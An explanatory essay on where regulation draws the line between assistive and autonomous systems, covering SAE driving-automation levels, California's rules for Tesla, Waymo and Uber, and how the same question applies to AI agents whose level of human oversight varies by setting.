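# Where assistance ends and autonomy begins in regulating AI agents

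## What depends on whether a system counts as assistive or autonomous?

Many laws divide automated machines and software into assistive systems, which help a person who remains responsible for the task, and autonomous systems, which perform the task without a person watching each step. Assistive systems usually carry lighter legal duties, because a person who is watching can catch a mistake and answer for it. When nobody is watching, lawmakers have to place the safeguard elsewhere, mostly with the maker. Regulators of cars and medical software have used versions of this division for years and now face it again with AI agents, programs that take actions on a user's behalf.

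In California, whether a car's software counts as assistive or autonomous affects which permits a ride service needs. In San Francisco, software steers and brakes both a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat and a Tesla carrying a paying passenger, but the Tesla has a person behind the wheel who must watch the road. The Waymo needs an autonomous-vehicle permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), and the Tesla does not. EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that Tesla's ride service runs on the kind of permit a limousine company holds, and that the person behind the wheel is legally the driver. The difference comes from the SAE levels, an engineering scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. California's autonomous-vehicle rules begin at Level 3, and Tesla's supervised system counts as Level 2.

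The distinction applies to each product, so one company can have both assistive and autonomous systems. In August 2026 Nevada authorised Tesla to carry paying passengers around Las Vegas in up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles, five times the number it allowed Waymo, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

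### What the law attaches to the line

California's rules show the consequences of this classification in detail. The state adopted new rules in April 2026, which the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes as the most comprehensive in the nation.

Most basically, the classification determines whether a system needs permission to operate. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, nobody may run a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as the rules allow. Even after granting permission, the DMV may limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The rules define that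 phrase as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the DMV waits for an investigation to finish. These rules cover only autonomous vehicles, so they don't give the DMV the same power over Level 2 cars.

A maker also needs the California DMV's approval before it sells or leases an autonomous vehicle or charges for rides in one, while a Level 2 feature needs no such approval. To qualify under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the maker of an ordinary car must first log at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads. A driverless car must pass two stages of testing, one with a test driver aboard and one without, which total 100,000 miles according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. For a heavy truck the total is a million. The maker must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable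 risk, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The maker must also certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed it for).

Incident reporting duties also depend on the classification. Makers of autonomous vehicles must report miles driven, collisions, hard braking, failures of the driving system and cars that become stuck in the road. Tesla does not have to file any autonomous-vehicle reports with the state for its Level 2 ride service, according to EVXL. A regulator that receives little data about assistive systems will have trouble finding out whether their lighter duties are justified.

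Liability is less clear-cut. When an autonomous car commits a moving violation, police can now send a notice to the manufacturer, whereas a Level 2 car has a legal driver they can cite. A maker that wants to deploy autonomous vehicles must also show that it can pay court judgments for deaths, injuries or property damage its vehicles cause, through insurance, a surety bond or its own funds. This requirement does not determine who is liable for a crash, and a court could still hold the maker of a Level 2 system partly responsible for one.

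The last consequence concerns advertising. A maker whose system counts as assistive has lighter duties but can't use some terms that suggest autonomy. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the California DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system could make trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. Tesla has since replaced the second name with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

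### Where the graded scales came from

All of this assumes that someone can tell where assistance stops. Engineers took up the problem decades before legislators did, and they proposed a scale rather than a single dividing line. The best-known early scale is in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that worked there alone. The realistic prospect was a machine that did part of the job under a person's supervision, and Sheridan and Verplank needed a way to describe how large that part was.

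They set out ten levels, which are unrelated to the later SAE levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and gives the person time to stop it. At level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 10 it decides everything, including whether to tell the person anything.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the one that matters most to a lawyer, though it looks small. If the supervisor is away, the action doesn't happen at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

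Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) broke up the single scale by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each a little or a lot, independently of the others. They took such care over the choice because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

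A single number can hide which functions a system performs. In a made-up example, a company uses one program to find a supplier. The program collects offers from two hundred firms, discards all but one and waits for a manager to click "approve", which puts it at level 5. A second program pays the same fixed rent on the first of every month and sends a receipt, which puts it at level 7. The single scale ranks the rent program as more autonomous, even though it gathers and analyses nothing and a person made its only decision years ago. The supplier program does the gathering, the analysing and most of the deciding. A law that based its duties on the single number would put the heavier ones on the rent payment. The manager's approval of the supplier is a real check, but a limited one, because the manager never saw the other 199 offers.

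### Four tests a law can use

To place a product on the scale from assistive to autonomous, a regulator needs a test and evidence to apply it to. The regulator could base the test on what the maker intends, what the system can do, what the maker tells the user to do, or what the user does in practice.

If classification depends on the maker's intent, a firm can settle its legal position before it builds anything, and the regulator can check that intent in the design documents. This approach also covers unfinished prototypes. A car that is meant to drive alone but still needs rescuing every few miles is not yet capable of autonomy, but a regulator wants it under a testing permit. The California DMV therefore counts a vehicle as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5, whether or not a test driver is supervising it.

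The maker of a product also writes the evidence used to classify it. A firm whose product really does need a driver to keep watch, and which describes it that way, is applying the category correctly. Another firm may write the same description to avoid the permit. This is classification gaming, which means designing or describing a product so that it falls in a lighter legal category while still posing the risk that the heavier category exists to catch. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell the two cases apart.

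A capability test narrows that opening because it depends on what the system can do, not on how the company describes it. But it needs a threshold, such as how many trips in a hundred a car must complete without help to count as capable of driving itself, and a software update can move a whole fleet across that threshold overnight. California has addressed part of the evidence problem by letting the DMV rely on any relevant information when it classifies a vehicle, including demonstrations by the manufacturer, other agencies' reports and the media. A finding about capability can help a firm as well as hurt it. When the California DMV held that Tesla's cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, it condemned the company's advertising but also gave Tesla a good argument that the cars needed no autonomous-vehicle permit.

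Instructions are the easiest thing to check, and they make clear what is expected of users, but they are also easy to change. Autosteer, a feature of the 2017 Tesla Model S, keeps the car in its lane. Version 8 of the car's software introduced a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel. In *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues suggested that this arguably turned Autosteer from a feature that automates steering into one that assists with it. If they are right, a rule about the driver's hands can move a product towards the assistive category without changing how well it steers. They also worried that some drivers would keep their hands off the wheel until the warnings started.

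The same study has some early evidence on what drivers do. Of 13 Tesla owners who completed a questionnaire, seven reported using Autopilot, the package that includes Autosteer, in rain or snow, conditions the owner's manual lists as harmful to its performance. Only six had learned about the system from the manual. Thirteen volunteers from around Boston, twelve of them men, are too few and too alike to show how common this is among drivers in general, but their answers do show that a written limit alone does not keep all drivers within it. The maker of an autonomous car has to certify that the car cannot drive itself outside its design conditions, whereas these owners could use Autopilot in snow.

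How people use a system in practice is the test closest to the actual danger. But it can't be applied before sale, when there are no users to observe, and a maker can fairly object if its system is reclassified because users ignored its instructions. That objection weakens once the maker has records showing that many users ignore the instructions and that the design makes this easy.

### Why AI agents are harder to place

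When the four tests are applied to a car, they concern a product whose design stays fixed between updates. AI agents are less settled, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term in research or industry. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. If independence is part of the definition, every agent counts as autonomous regardless of how a customer uses it. For legal purposes, it works better to define an AI agent more plainly, as software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making purchases. This leaves open whether a person checks those actions, as regulators need the definition to do.

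Whether a system counts as assistive or autonomous can change from one session to the next. On Monday, a programmer might have a coding agent ask before every command and read each request, which is level 5 on the old undersea scale. On Tuesday she changes a setting so that the agent runs commands without asking, and she reads a summary at the end, which is level 7. On Wednesday she switches the requests back on and approves forty of them without reading any. This is formally level 5 again, but in practice it differs very little from Tuesday.

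The maker intended all three ways of working. The agent had the same capabilities throughout and could have worked unwatched on Monday too. The instructions probably didn't change either, if they were just a line advising users to check the agent's work. Only a test of how the agent is used in practice distinguishes Monday from Wednesday, and a regulator cannot run that test in advance. The programmer's own account may also be unreliable. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 user study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of their own role while working with agents, and some misunderstood when they needed to take over.

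One response is to reassess an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or context of use. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) recommend this in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a method for organisations to rate the risk of their own agents. California already has a similar rule for car makers that hold a permit. They must obtain a modified permit before making any of seven kinds of change, including a change to the level of automation, according to Inside Global Tech. The programmer did not need anyone's approval to make the equivalent change in a settings menu on Tuesday morning.

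## How do the SAE levels decide who is driving?

A car can change its level of automation during a trip, much as the programmer's agent did between Monday and Wednesday. Someone might leave home with no automation on, use adaptive cruise control on the main road and then turn on a traffic-jam system on the motorway. The SAE levels allow for this because they apply to individual features rather than whole cars. A feature is one driving function in one set of conditions, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use.

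SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. It first issued the document in 2014 and took most of the levels from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. The 2021 edition is a joint text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has marked its own version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

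### The parts of the driving task

J3016 divides driving into parts, and each level shares those parts differently between a person and the software. The largest part is the dynamic driving task, which covers everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing the destination and the time of travel.

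Two of these jobs, watching and responding, are together called object and event detection and response. If a ladder falls off the lorry ahead, someone or something has to notice it, recognise it as an obstacle, and brake or steer around it. Much of the classification depends on who is responsible for doing this.

The fallback is the response when a component fails or the car reaches the edge of its operational design domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or the car comes to a stable stop that reduces the chance of a crash, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. SAE treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. Software may drive well in a traffic jam but have no reliable way to get off the road when a radar sensor fails.

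The operational design domain can be very narrow. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A narrow domain can make a high level easy to reach, and SAE notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at Level 4 for decades. A Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder to engineer.

Only sustained control counts as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and doesn't change the driver's role, so it doesn't raise a car above Level 0. Conventional cruise control doesn't either, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front is doing.

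### Five questions and four features

J3016 contains a flow chart for assigning levels. Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, a set of slides on a joint project of six carmakers, put a similar chart into plain yes-or-no questions. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. Does the feature keep control of steering or speed, responding to what is around the car? If not, it is Level 0.
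2. Does it control both? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Must the driver supervise it during normal operation? If so, it is Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only in limited conditions? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car in front while the driver steers. It passes the first question and fails the second, so it is Level 1.

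Super Cruise, a General Motors feature for hands-free motorway driving, controls both steering and speed. Being hands-free doesn't affect its level, because none of the five questions is about hands. It is Level 2 because it stops at the third question. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in an interview with SAE International that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong, so the driver has to keep watching. A camera checks the driver's face, and the feature turns itself off if the driver isn't paying enough attention.

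Mercedes's Drive Pilot was a traffic-jam system that let drivers watch videos or play games while it was on, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. It worked only in daylight and good weather, at speeds up to 64 km/h, on congested motorways that Mercedes had mapped in detail. The driver didn't have to supervise it but had to be ready to take over, which made it Level 3.

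A Waymo taxi with nobody in the driver's seat needs neither a supervisor nor a fallback driver, but it operates only in certain places and conditions, so it is Level 4. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) gives it the same level. To reach Level 5, it would have to drive wherever a typical human driver reasonably could.

Remote help complicates the last case. A driverless taxi might have to cross a double yellow line to get past a double-parked van. Wendling would call it Level 4 if someone in an operations centre sends instructions that the taxi carries out, and Level 3 if that person steers the taxi with a joystick, even though the manoeuvre would look the same to a pedestrian.

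### Who has to watch the road

The third question, whether the driver must supervise, separates Level 2 from Level 3. A feature can therefore handle more kinds of driving than another and still have a lower level.

A higher SAE level does not mean a better or more sophisticated system. SAE warns readers against treating the numbers as a ranking, because the levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal". For example, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes has dropped Drive Pilot from its new S-Class in favour of MB.Drive Assist Pro, which it is bringing to selected Californian cities in December 2026. The newer system assists for the whole trip, in cities as well as on motorways. It changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights, as 凤凰网 described. But it is Level 2, because the driver must hold the wheel, watch the road and take responsibility.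 Drive Pilot, which worked best in a crawling queue, was Level 3.

Tellis made a similar comparison with a traffic-jam feature designed in three ways. A passenger might not be able to tell the three designs apart on a clear road, but they differ when the car comes to a broken-down vehicle or debris that the feature was not built to handle. In the Level 2 design, the software doesn't have to detect the problem, because the driver should be watching the road. In the Level 3 design, it must detect that it is nearing its limits early enough for a driver who is looking elsewhere to take over. In the Level 4 design, it must find a safe place to stop by itself.

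A maker still cannot correctly call a feature Level 3 unless the software can do the whole dynamic driving task within its design conditions. It is less clear whether the maker must call it Level 3 once the software can do that. SAE International describes Level 2 features as capable of only limited detection and response, which suggests an upper limit, but it also presents the elements of each level as minimum capabilities. If they are minimums, a feature that could drive alone remains Level 2 as long as its maker designs it for a driver who supervises it.

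### Levels that nobody can measure

Section 8.2 of J3016 supports the second reading. According to its heading, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's design intent. The SAE International committee saw no practical way to specify a complete set of tests for identifying a feature's level. A tester could record 10,000 kilometres of faultless driving and still not know whether the manufacturer expected somebody to be watching. The manufacturer therefore assigns the level based on its knowledge of how it designed, developed and tested the feature. The design and the instructions to users determine each person's role.

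J3016's levels describe who is supposed to be driving, so poor performance by the software or the person doesn't automatically change the level. A Level 5 feature that gets stuck on one particular road is still Level 5. A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature still has the duty to take over, and a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver.

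The same reasoning applies to test vehicles. A company developing a Level 4 taxi may put an employee behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The taxi could follow the same route, make the same manoeuvres and need the same number of interventions as a Level 2 car supervised by a customer. Under section 8.2, the taxi is still Level 4, and SAE considers it incorrect to class it as Level 2 merely because testing requires a supervisor.

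This rule makes sense because it distinguishes a test driver, whom the company plans to do without after the trial, from a customer who has to supervise the finished product. If supervision during testing settled the level, every driverless taxi would start out classified as Level 2 and would not need California's testing permit.

A maker's stated level is hard to verify because the maker knows its own intentions better than anyone else does. According to Wendling, one check is that a company would risk serious liability if it promised Level 3 but sold a feature that needed constant attention, and its competitors would probably expose it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, similarly treats a stated level as the developer's promise to the public about what a feature can do.

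Both checks work best against a maker that claims too high a level. A maker that claims too low a level has promised its customers less than the car can do, so they have little to sue over. Section 8.2 refers to "production design intent" but doesn't explain how to classify a feature that a company sells for supervised use while planning to remove the supervision later. That question bears on Tesla's classification.

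Outsiders can still challenge a label. For example, SAE accepts that someone might correctly point out that a supposed Level 4 feature is really Level 3 because it sometimes relies on a remote person for the fallback. But the outsider has to know how the company runs its operations centre to make that argument.

### What the document leaves out

J3016 is a taxonomy and sets no requirements. The committee warns against calling a feature unsafe just because it doesn't meet the definition of a level. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), the safety engineer Philip Koopman accepted that J3016 was never presented as a safety standard, but added that a Level 2 or Level 3 car that met only the minimum in the definitions would probably be unsafe.

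Level 2 depends on a person who keeps watching, but SAE International doesn't require the feature to monitor that person. It notes that monitoring is mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3, as a guard against misuse and over-reliance. A feature with an eye-tracking camera and one with no monitoring can therefore both be Level 2. In a 2021 interview, Wendling said that every Level 2 system then on the road had some form of monitoring, but that drivers had beaten Tesla's steering-wheel sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel.

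Under J3016, features at Levels 3 and 4 must prevent people from using them outside their design conditions, but Level 2 features don't have to. The standard therefore didn't require Tesla's cars to block Autopilot, a Level 2 feature, in the rain or snow where some drivers in Seppelt and colleagues' study used it.

The SAE committee avoids "autonomous" and "self-driving" because people use them in conflicting ways, and it rejects "qualified or fractional" levels such as 2.5. Some companies call their advanced supervised systems "Level 2+". The 2021 text doesn't mention that label, but Wendling said, "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus." She explained that a maker cannot claim its car does the whole driving task except when it makes a mistake, because a driver who must watch for those mistakes is still doing part of the task.

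The label "Level 2+" has nonetheless stayed in use. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposed that SAE or legislators define it as a Level 2 feature that can also take the car through junctions or motorway interchanges. He argues that supervising a car that turns left across traffic is a different job from supervising one that stays in its lane, but the official levels class both as Level 2.

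### The Level 3 takeover problem

At Level 3, SAE calls the person in the driver's seat a "fallback-ready user" rather than a driver or passenger. This person doesn't have to watch the road but must be receptive and able to take over. The committee illustrates receptivity with a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it.

SAE International's J3016 is unclear about how much time the person should get to take over. According to one passage, the system should keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request to intervene. According to another, the request must come early enough for the person to respond appropriately. Several seconds may satisfy both conditions for someone glancing at a phone. But if someone absorbed in a film needs twelve seconds to understand what is happening and the car provides eight, the maker has met the first condition and arguably failed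 the second. A United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping in slow traffic sets the period at ten seconds, which Koopman considered too short for complicated situations at higher speeds.

If nobody responds, the car may follow what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in its lane, but J3016 doesn't require one for Level 3. Without one, the software could switch itself off and leave nobody driving.

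Some failures may come without a request to take over. The fallback-ready user is supposed to react to "evident" faults in the vehicle, such as SAE's example of a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side. Koopman doubted that users would manage this, since he had seen even people who were actively driving carry on with a completely flat tyre, apparently unaware of it. Wendling gave a more reassuring account of Level 3, in which the car deals with everything urgent before it hands over, as German law already required. That would be a sensible design rule, but it is hard to reconcile with the burst-tyre example, where the person must notice the fault from how the car feels and respond.

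Carmakers knew that the handover was unsolved. Tellis reported that bringing back a driver who had stopped watching still "requires invention". Koopman described some ways around the problem. A maker could monitor the person closely, although that takes away much of the appeal of being allowed to look elsewhere. It could restrict the feature to slow traffic, where stopping in the lane is fairly safe, provided the car also detects every relevant fault. Or it could build a car that always brings itself to a safe stop, which would make it Level 4 by definition. A car that can usually pull onto the shoulder, but would be stuck on a bridge without one, remains Level 3.

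Several carmakers have since pulled back from Level 3. BMW plans to stop offering its system on the 7 Series, and Stellantis has shelved one that never reached the market, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The analysts it cites blame narrow operating conditions, high costs and infrequent use. The article adds that carmakers face higher testing costs and legal risk once responsibility moves to the car. The retreat is therefore only weak evidence that the takeover duty itself is unworkable.

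### An engineering vocabulary in legal use

Much of the criticism of the levels is that they make poor safety rules, which their defenders say they were never meant to be. Wendling sees J3016 as a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent, and whose vocabulary its critics needed to have the argument at all. "Self-driving" can mean that a car has no driver on board, that nobody is driving, or just that software is doing some of the driving. A carmaker and its sensor supplier need more exact terms before there is a car to test, and classifying by design intent suits that purpose well.

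SAE International describes the levels in J3016 as technical, not legal, and cautions that "driver" may mean something else in law. Use of J3016 is voluntary, and SAE makes each user responsible for deciding whether it suits a particular purpose. On this view, whoever puts the levels into law is responsible for their legal use. The US Department of Transportation nevertheless adopted the six levels in its federal policy on automated vehicles, which helped make them a de facto global standard, according to Heavy Duty Trucking.

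That defence is only partly convincing. J3016 lists "answering questions of scope" in laws and regulations among its purposes, and the German report behind the levels was about the legal consequences of automation. The committee plainly expected lawmakers to use its categories to define which vehicles a rule covers.

Still, SAE acknowledged in section 8.2 that no complete test could verify the level a manufacturer claims. A legislator who read that section could have let regulators weigh other evidence, as California did. Koopman went further, arguing in 2022 that no government should write the SAE levels into its safety regulations.

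## How did firms keep automated cars in the assistive category?

Since 2016, firms in California have argued that cars that steer, brake and turn corners by themselves fall outside the state's rules for autonomous vehicles. They rely on section 38750 of the state's Vehicle Code, which defines an autonomous vehicle by what its technology can do without a person controlling or monitoring it, and excludes driver assistance.

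Tesla (2025) quoted the exclusion in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. The exclusion covers adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, traffic-jam assistance and similar systems, provided they are "not capable, collectively or singularly, of driving the vehicle" without a person's active control or monitoring. Tesla summarized California law as excluding Level 2 cars.

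The passage doesn't mention levels, though, and its application depends largely on what "capable" means. Suppose a car finishes 95 trips in 100 with nobody touching the controls and would hit something on the other five. It is capable of driving unmonitored if the word means that it usually succeeds, but not if it means that it can do so safely. On the first reading, a Level 2 system becomes autonomous once its software is good enough, whatever the manual says. On the second, a maker can keep its system in the assistive category for as long as the maker can point to dangerous failures.

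The DMV's detailed rules don't fully settle this. Its general definition, which the CPUC cites in its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers technology with "the capability of performing the dynamic driving task" without active physical control or monitoring. The DMV's testing rules also take account of a maker's plans, through the phrase "designed with the goal of".

### Uber's sixteen cars

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers around San Francisco in Volvos that drove themselves while an Uber employee sat behind the wheel. Twenty companies already held California testing permits, but Uber had not applied for one. Anthony Levandowski, who ran its self-driving programme, argued that the law covered cars that could drive without anyone controlling or monitoring them, and that Uber's cars weren't ready to do that. He also pointed out that Tesla owners used Autopilot all over the state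 without a permit.

On the day of the launch, the DMV wrote to Uber and threatened legal action unless it stopped until it had a permit. Uber carried on for a week. The DMV then revoked the registrations of its 16 cars, saying that Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, and Uber moved them to Arizona. Uber got a California testing permit in March 2017.

Levandowski was right that the cars needed a person watching. But that alone didn't take them outside the definition in section 38750, because the section also requires a test driver to sit in the driver's seat and monitor the car.

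The comparison with Autopilot is harder to dismiss, because both cars steered and braked while a person watched, and a pedestrian had no reason to care which company employed that person. The best reason to classify them differently is the design-intent rule in section 8.2 of J3016. Uber meant to remove its employee after the trials, whereas Tesla was selling a feature to people who would have to keep supervising it. Even in 2016 that reason was a little weak, because Tesla had announced two months earlier that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving.

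### What Tesla told the DMV in 2020

In October 2020 Tesla began testing Full Self-Driving beta, its software for city streets, with a small group of employees and customers. The software went well beyond keeping a car in its lane, turning at junctions and responding to traffic lights. The DMV asked Tesla how it classified the software. Tesla's lawyers replied in a series of letters, which became public in 2021 after the legal-documents site PlainSite requested them.

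In the letters, Tesla classified the software as Level 2. It listed things the software could not reliably recognise or respond to, including debris in the road, emergency vehicles, construction zones and bad weather, so the driver still did part of the object and event detection and response. Tesla also told the DMV that it did not expect improvements large enough to shift the whole driving task to the software, so the final release would also be Level 2. Any autonomous features would come later, with whatever permits they needed.

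The prediction about the final release mattered more than the list of weaknesses, because a prototype of a driverless car can have any number of weaknesses. The prediction was also hard to reconcile with what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling investors and customers. In January 2021 Musk said he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. A DMV memo from March 2021 records that Tesla's director of Autopilot software said Musk's public statements did not match engineering reality.

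### Was it a Level 4 prototype?

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised the SAE levels, argued in 2021 that the beta was a Level 4 feature under test. If so, Tesla's customers were acting as test drivers without the training that California requires.

The argument that cars running Tesla's beta were test vehicles relies on the DMV's definition at the time. The definition required hardware and software that perform the dynamic driving task when engaged, and the beta steered, braked and responded to traffic across whole trips. It also required a person to supervise the vehicle continuously. Tesla treated its instruction to watch the road as proof of Level 2, but the same instruction fits a test vehicle equally well.

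The two remaining clauses conflict. One excludes driver assistance that cannot perform the driving task without constant monitoring. The other ties the definition to SAE Levels 3 to 5. Widen and Koopman relied on the second and on J3016's rule about design intent. As evidence of intent, they could cite the product's name, the word "beta" and years of promises that the cars would drive themselves. The promises also suggest Level 4 rather than Level 3, because a car that makes a trip with no action from the person in the driver's seat can't be relying on that person as its fallback.

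Tesla's strongest reply is that levels apply to individual features, whatever the company hopes to build later. A maker can sell a supervised feature today while working on an unsupervised one. If the later plan reclassified the earlier feature, every carmaker with a driverless research programme would need a testing permit for its motorway assistance. Under J3016, the manufacturer also assigns the level, and Tesla had done so in writing to a regulator with power over its licences. The exclusion for driver assistance depends on what a system can do, and Tesla had listed specific ways its feature fell short.

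This reply is good if there were two separate features, but much weaker if the driverless product is the same software with a better record, because the "Level 2 feature" would then have been the prototype all along. Tesla (2026) later told the CPUC that it had run an autonomous ride service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, which is roughly what Widen and Koopman would have expected. But the software that Tesla's customers used in California was still a supervised Level 2 system, as predicted in the letters. It would help to know how much the software differs between the two places, and Tesla didn't explain this in its filing.

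The DMV told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether Tesla's beta software fell under its autonomous-vehicle rules, but it did not reclassify the software. Under the old wording, Tesla probably had a stronger argument than its critics about the software's capability but a weaker one about its purpose. The wording of the current testing rules would make the critics' case easier to bring.

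### A ride service with a driver in the seat

Tesla's Bay Area ride service raises the same problem with paying passengers. According to Tesla (2025), the service began in July 2025 and had completed more than 40,000 rides by the end of October, almost all of them using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at some point. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that it lacked the permits for autonomous rides. It holds a charter-carrier permit and puts what it called a "safety driver" in every car. Robotaxi companies use the same term for employees who monitor test vehicles.

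Tesla has a reasonable case for treating this as ordinary driver assistance. Ride-hailing drivers in California may already use a Level 2 system in a Toyota or a Ford without asking the state for permission. Tesla said the driver remains "the primary safeguard". Its drivers must pass classroom and behind-the-wheel training and face routine audits afterwards, so they are better prepared than the customers Widen and Koopman worried about. The software also gives warnings and turns off for the rest of the drive if the driver doesn't show enough attention.

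The safety evidence is weaker than the legal argument. Tesla had reported three incidents involving the service to the federal road-safety regulator. In one, a passenger opened a door into the path of a cyclist, and in the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind. Tesla blamed none of them on the software. But if the average ride was ten miles, 40,000 rides come to 400,000 miles. Tesla puts the US average at one crash per 702,000 miles, so an average driver would have had about half a crash over that distance. Even if the software caused no crashes, 400,000 miles is too short a distance to distinguish a very safe service from an ordinary one.

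Tesla also reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, about nine times better than the national figure. This comparison is between Teslas, on roads where their drivers chose to use Autopilot, and all kinds of cars on all kinds of roads. Tesla's figure also measures the driver and the software together, because a person is supposed to supervise throughout.

Tesla also cited research by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body, which linked driver assistance to fewer crashes and insurance claims. The research covered five technologies, all Level 0 under J3016: two kinds of automatic emergency braking for hazards ahead, automatic braking in reverse, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot detection. It may well be right about them, but it doesn't show that a driver supervises a car well when the software does nearly all the driving.

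### What Waymo and Uber asked for

In August 2025, the CPUC opened a proceeding on autonomous passenger services and asked, among other things, what to do about rides in Level 2 cars. Waymo and Uber both have commercial reasons to want heavier duties on Tesla. In their proposals, they nonetheless accepted that a supervised car differs from an autonomous one, and asked for some duties on supervised cars.

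Uber wanted rules on how carriers describe such cars, to protect passengers from misleading claims. Waymo (2026) asked the commission to stop carriers from calling a Level 2 service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". It also wanted carriers to get each rider's consent before a trip, using a form that lists what the car's software can do and explains that the driver must monitor it continuously. Waymo had earlier proposed that Level 2 carriers file the same quarterly reports required of companies that run autonomous cars with a driver aboard. These cover trip times, locations, miles driven, collisions, traffic citations, wheelchair access and environmental impact.

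Tesla accepted some regulation. It supported driver training, safety information for drivers and customers, and advance notice that a ride may use Level 2 technology. It opposed mandatory consent, the quarterly reports and any new rule on names.

Tesla based its argument about consent on J3016, under which a Level 2 driver decides when to switch the system on. It said that requiring a passenger's agreement would be "antithetical to the functionality" of such a system. This reads too much into J3016, an engineering document that divides work between a driver and software and has no bearing on what a carrier owes its customers. Tesla also said that a driver should respect a passenger's request to drive manually, so it already accepts that passengers can have a say. Its practical objections are better: riders have agreed to the terms of service before booking, and a consent step could be hard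 for some people with disabilities or limited English.

Tesla argued that reporting would produce a large amount of data of little value, that the commission could ask for information about a particular trip whenever it needed to, and that the burden might discourage carriers from using a technology that saves lives. Some of this is fair, since wheelchair access is a proper concern for a transport regulator but has nothing to do with whether the driver is watching the road.

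Tesla's position on reports is hard to reconcile with its position on insurance. In October 2025 it opposed extra insurance for Level 2 services, arguing that the commission's record contained no evidence of increased risk. In November it opposed regular reports that could supply such evidence. Tesla pointed to the crash reports that federal regulators collect, but a regulator can't calculate a crash rate from those without also knowing the miles driven. A shorter report covering crashes, driver takeovers and miles driven with the software engaged would answer most of Tesla's complaint about volume and still let the commission check the claim that supervision works.

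A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much less a regulator learns about the supervised service. Traffic lights failed across part of the city, and some Waymo cars waited at dark junctions for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. The commission's 2024 reporting rules already defined this kind of stop as one lasting two minutes or more. Waymo could therefore report 1,593 such stops in the affected area during the outage, among the 829 cars that were there at some point. It said that the cars resolved more than 96% of the stops by driving on autonomously, and that some stops had other causes, such as congestion.

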